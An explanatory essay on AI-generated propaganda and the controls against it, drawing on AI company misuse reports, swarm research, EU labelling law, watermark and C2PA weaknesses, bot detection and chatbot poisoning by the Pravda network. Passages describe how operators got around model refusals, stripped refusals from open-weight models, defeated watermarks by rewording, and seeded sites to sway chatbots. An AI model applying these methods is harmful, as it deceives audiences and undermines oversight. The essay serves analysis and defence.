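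International tests will soon measure some of the relevant skills. In 2028 the International Computer and Information Literacy Study will include tasks on AI for pupils aged 13 and 14. In 2029 the OECD's PISA tests of 15-year-olds will add an assessment of media and AI literacy. Pupils will work in simulations of social media and AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. ACER, the Australian research body that will run PISA, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part.

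In 2026, the OECD published *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues), a first draft of its plan for the assessment. The expert group behind it includes the media literacy researcher Renee Hobbs and Jon Roozenbeek, who tested the *Bad News* game.

The results should be a better guide to pupils' skills than the Media Literacy Index. They could show, for example, whether Finnish pupils do better than their reading scores would predict. But a difference between two countries' scores won't show that lessons caused it. A pupil may also judge a simulated chatbot's sources correctly and still be open to persuasion by a real one. To measure resistance, the assessment would have to record whether pupils' opinions changed during a conversation, and many parents and governments would object to an official test designed to change children's political views.

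The results will probably not appear until 2030, because the OECD scheduled the first results of the 2025 round for September 2026. By then the pupils who took the test will be using different AI systems.

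## Controls on AI systems and on the spread of what they produce

A warning about chatbots helps only people who remember it when they need it. Companies and governments can also place controls on the AI systems that produce propaganda and on each step by which it reaches an audience.

One French case involved nearly all of those steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how LKM Company, a digital advertising agency, used the chatbot Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 invented news websites. Each site had its own X account, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on the posts. The sites took different political sides for different audiences, apparently depending on who was paying.

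| Step | Control | What happened in this case |
|---|---|---|
| The operator asks for articles | Training the model to refuse, and usage rules | Rewriting a news story with a slant looked like ordinary editing |
| The requests accumulate | Monitoring by the AI company | Anthropic found the account and banned it |
| The text leaves the model | Marking of output | Invented bylines presented the articles as human work |
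| Fake accounts open | Account verification | Most opened within two months, many with AI-generated photographs |
| The accounts and sites publish | Detection of coordination | Almost identical articles appeared within three minutes of each other |
| Readers find the material | Ranking and advertising rules | The agency wrote the articles to raise the sites' search rankings |

An operator skilled enough to evade one of these controls will often evade the next. Three controls that would each stop half of the propaganda when used alone would therefore probably let through more than an eighth of it when used together, which is the share expected if they worked independently.

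### Swarms of AI accounts

Anthropic traced LKM's sites to a single operator because they shared the same hosting, and their almost simultaneous articles were a further sign of coordination. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that later networks may not publish in such obvious unison. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that:

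- keep lasting identities and memories;
- pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to the responses they get;
- need little human supervision; and
- can work on several platforms.

A swarm might first map a social network to find its communities and what each one believes. It could then place accounts in each community that use local slang, realistic photographs and irregular posting times. The accounts would try many versions of a message, see which drew the best response and pass that version on to the other accounts.

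People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Someone who sees a sports forum and a parents' group reach the same view might take their agreement as evidence for it, even if one operator wrote all the posts. This is the band wagon device with an invented crowd. Recognising the device doesn't help much, because the reader still can't tell that the crowd is fake.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms are designed. They also acknowledge that the fake Twitter accounts run by people at Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. One percent of users saw 70% of that operation's content. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that constrained such operations. But cheaper writing alone would not have widened that audience. An AI swarm would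 also have to win real followers, which most documented operations have failed to do.

### How much attention real operations won

Anthropic and OpenAI rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A 1 means that the material stayed within one community on one platform, a 4 that mainstream media carried it, and a 5 that prominent people amplified it. The scale measures how far the material spread but not how many people believed it.

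OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes something close to a natural experiment. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both posts, so the difference in views probably came from the accounts.

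Other operators tried to build an audience from nothing. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns, one against American data centres and one against tariffs. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI has a stake in the matter because it wants to build data centres, but the company did not claim that foreign propaganda had caused the opposition to data centres. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

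| Operation | Audience that investigators observed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 and 2 |
| LKM's news sites | Little engagement | 2 |
| A Turkish company's 1,000 fake accounts, aimed at Malaysia | No sign of spread to real communities | 2 |
| "International Burke Institute" | Few views per post, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels | Low 3 |
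| Rybar | Wide spread through established accounts | High 3 |
| Comments and articles defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Single-digit engagement on Facebook, but some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| Russian-run radio output in the Central African Republic | Daily FM broadcasts | 4 |

Anthropic likewise concludes that most of the content it found drew little or no real engagement, and that state radio and television gave propaganda its widest reach.

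"Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America covered in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, travelled furthest and received the highest rating. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that it was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, but also to make fake leaked documents. They relied heavily on real people as well. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, their front organisation hired local researchers, who did original work without knowing that their employers were Russian.

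Google similarly reported in January 2025 that propagandists were using its Gemini model for research, translation and drafting, which saved time but gave them no new abilities. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, described a more successful operation that May. It linked 77 campaigns to Storm-1516, a Russian network whose stories sometimes reached millions of people. Storm-1516 used AI, but it also staged videos with actors and paid influencers to post them.

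The AI companies' evidence covers only the operations they catch, and the companies have an interest in showing that their controls work. Anthropic also banned several operators before they could build an audience, so some of the low figures may reflect successful enforcement. Engagement is a poor measure of harassment. In one of Anthropic's cases, operators cloned a real activist's account and used it to talk with his contacts inside Iran, which could do serious harm even with an audience of a dozen.

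None of these operations was a full swarm. The platform aimed at Malaysia came closest. Its software made new accounts look established before using them and tracked the views they generated. In Bangladesh, one man's software produced false stories in fixed batches and scheduled YouTube videos weeks ahead. It needed little supervision but did not adapt to its audience.

### What AI companies can stop

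Refusals often delay an operator without stopping the operation. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the operation had gone ahead anyway. The campaign still failed to find an audience. Its most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views, and the operator reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The removals seem to have hurt the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

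Operators also adapt to refusals. When Claude refused to help name real people as militants for the Russian operation in the Central African Republic, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

Monitoring can catch misuse that refusals miss, because many requests look harmless on their own. OpenAI (2025) says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. An AI company can also see an operation while its operators are still planning it, before they post anything. It cannot see what happens to the text after it leaves the model, so it has to share what it knows with platforms and other companies. By publishing their findings, AI companies now do some of the work that the Active Measures Working Group did for the American government.

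That gives private firms a good deal of power over political speech. A critic quoted by WDBO objected that AI companies make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. OpenAI's investigators say in an OpenAI Forum discussion that they look for deception and hidden coordination and leave legitimate debate alone. The rule is sensible, but outsiders can't easily check how the company applies it because only the company sees the conversations.

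Operators can avoid company controls by using an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can't read the conversations or ban the user, and further training can remove the model's refusals or, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, make it more persuasive. The Chinese operator's reports described locally run versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models. Company controls still catch some operators, such as those behind the Chinese campaigns against data centres and tariffs, who used ChatGPT even though Chinese models were available. But only controls on accounts and distribution work equally well whichever model wrote the text.

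### Testing models for persuasion before release

In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, rules for testing models for severe risks. Persuasion was one of the four risks the company tracked, and it promised not to release a model that still scored "high" on any of them after safeguards were added. In 2024 GPT-4o scored "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This moved the main check from before a model's release to afterwards. The operations OpenAI has caught had modest reach, which gives the decision some support, but investigations can't measure persuasion in private conversations that break no rule.

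Other developers and regulators have moved towards testing. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework in September 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published that July, commits its signatories, including OpenAI, to assess this risk.

Schroeder and colleagues want the leading companies to submit their models to standardised persuasion tests. The design of these tests would matter a great deal, because a chatbot that changes opinions in a conversation people have agreed to may hardly affect those who never bring up politics. Testers would also have to give an open-weight model the extra training that a propagandist could give it, because the developer can't withdraw the model once it is released.

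### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to disclose the use of AI. Some duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems, and others on deployers, which use them. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, summarises those that matter most for propaganda:

- People must learn that they are dealing with an AI system, such as a customer service chatbot, unless this is obvious.
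- Providers must mark artificial text, images, video and sound in a form that machines can detect.
- Deployers must label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

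The European Commission finalised a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling on 10 June 2026. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The first draft, from December 2025, asked providers to combine signed records with invisible watermarks because neither method is reliable by itself.

The labelling duty does not apply to text that a person reviews before publication and for which someone takes editorial responsibility (Usercentrics, which sells compliance software, describes this as an exemption for editorial control). Newspapers therefore don't have to label every article that an AI system helped to edit. The exemption could also cover propaganda that goes through an editor, since in several of Anthropic's cases Russian state media used Claude to sub-edit copy in newsrooms where people checked it.

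A covert operator is unlikely to label anything, with or without an exemption. The duty on providers is more useful because it doesn't depend on the propagandist's cooperation. But even a label that reaches readers may inform them without making the message less persuasive, as Gallegos and colleagues found.

### How watermarks and signed records fail

To watermark text, a company changes how its model chooses words. University of Maryland researchers published a well-known method in 2023. Before each word, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into two halves, and the model slightly favours one of them. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the favoured words:

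z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

T is the number of words in the text, and g is the number that come from the favoured half. A higher z means that chance is less likely to explain the count. If 130 words in a 200-word article come from the favoured half, z is 4.2, and unmarked text would score that high less than once in 50,000 times. A 20-word comment with the same proportion has 13 favoured words and a z of only 1.3. About one unmarked comment in eight would score as high, so this test is of little use against fake accounts that post short comments.

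Rewording or translating a text with another model also replaces the favoured words. Propagandists already try to hide AI writing. OpenAI found that someone had garbled an article on a Ghanaian news site by deleting the dashes ChatGPT had used. Watermarks in pictures can survive cropping and compression, but determined users can often damage them by adding noise or having another model redraw the image. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can usually switch the watermark off.

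Signed provenance records help honest publishers prove where their material came from. Under a standard called C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed a file, then signs the record with a cryptographic key. If someone alters the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

A screenshot doesn't keep the signed record of a picture's origin, and many websites remove it when users upload a picture. Most genuine photographs have no such record, so a missing one doesn't show that a picture is fake. The signature is only as reliable as the device that produces it. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image it had not taken. Even an accurate record can't stop someone from putting a false caption under a real photograph.

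### Coordination, ranking and money

Platforms can look for fake accounts without judging whether their posts are true. Detectors usually search for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, such as those that share the same links within minutes. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run such detectors continuously and submit them to public audits. They suggest testing the detectors against simulated swarms of fake accounts, because real swarms could learn to imitate a grassroots campaign.

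Even a good detector of fake accounts would make many mistakes. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts and 1% of them are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real accounts would flag 90,000 fake accounts and 99,000 real ones. The platform could reasonably ask everyone flagged to verify themselves, but if it banned them all, it would remove more real accounts than fake ones.

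Schroeder and colleagues also propose optional "AI shields", which would let users label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm. Swarms could corrupt the shields by reporting their opponents as fake. Community Notes might have the same weakness if fake raters posed as members of both political camps.

Platforms have a financial reason to tolerate fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures they show to advertisers. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose ending payments for content that swarms spread, discounting artificial engagement in rankings and requiring audited figures on bot traffic. In the Malaysian case, someone requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Those views would be worth much less if the ranking ignored them.

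If a platform refuses to act, Schroeder and colleagues suggest removing it from app stores or advertising markets. They acknowledge that a government could use such powers against platforms it dislikes.

Propagandists whose posts reach few people can buy advertisements to reach more. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June 2026 case planned to combine ordinary Facebook posts with advertisements, and to keep backup accounts in case the platform caught them. Checks on who pays for advertisements would make it harder to use them this way.

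### Proof of personhood

Another way to limit fake accounts is to require each one to belong to a different person. In 2024 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and other organisations proposed a version called "personhood credentials". A trusted body, such as a government office, would check each person once and issue a single digital credential. The holder could then prove to a website that they were a real person without revealing which one. Each site would see a different pseudonym for the holder but the same one on every visit, so nobody could use one credential to open a thousand accounts on a site, and sites could not match their records.

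World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises to check that each person signs up only once. In 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected in Kenya.

Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation harder, but they list several objections. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric scans threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Rules that require real names would also expose dissidents and whistleblowers. There is evidence of this danger in OpenAI's report, which describes a Chinese operation that claimed to have pressured dissidents through their families.

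One proposal is to let verified people post anonymously, with repeated checks to catch stolen accounts. This protects dissidents only if the body that issues the credentials can't connect a credential to its holder's posts. An authoritarian government that issued the credentials could also refuse them to its critics.

Schroeder and colleagues also suggest a small subscription fee, which would avoid identity checks. At $1 a month, a thousand accounts would cost $12,000 a year. That might deter a lone spammer, but Rybar's most ambitious proposal for a campaign in Africa had an annual budget of up to $600,000. The fee could also keep out ordinary users in poor countries.

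Proof that an account belongs to a person does not show that the person wrote its posts or knows whose interests the posts serve. Dark Clark's local researchers were real people acting in good faith and would have passed any such check.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

Some propaganda seems to have few human readers. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Nukta reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but according to The Decoder, one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was probably trying to influence chatbots, a tactic called "LLM grooming".

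The articles could reach a chatbot in two ways. A developer might include them in the text used to train a model, or the chatbot might find them when it searches the web to answer a question. A company can quickly exclude the sites from search, but removing what a model learned in training is much harder.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about 33% of their answers. Some of the questions assumed the false claim was true, or imitated a user who wanted help spreading it.

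Academic researchers found a much lower rate in a smaller audit later that year. The four chatbots they tested repeated false claims in about 5% of answers and referred to Kremlin-linked sites in about 8%. Those references tended to appear when a question concerned an obscure claim that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers therefore blamed gaps in the available information more than deliberate manipulation, but they called their audit preliminary and narrow.

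Both results can be right, because the audits used different questions and different chatbots. Neither audit sampled ordinary users' questions, so neither measures how often people encounter these claims. If one question in 10,000 concerned such a story, even NewsGuard's rate would mean about one false answer per 30,000 questions. The audits also cannot establish that the articles have changed what models learn in training, since a chatbot with web search may quote a page published that morning.

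The remedy depends on the explanation. AI companies can block the network's known addresses, but its operators can register new ones, as those behind Doppelgänger did. If the main problem is a lack of reliable coverage, chatbots will need accurate reporting to draw on, and someone will have to pay reporters to produce it.
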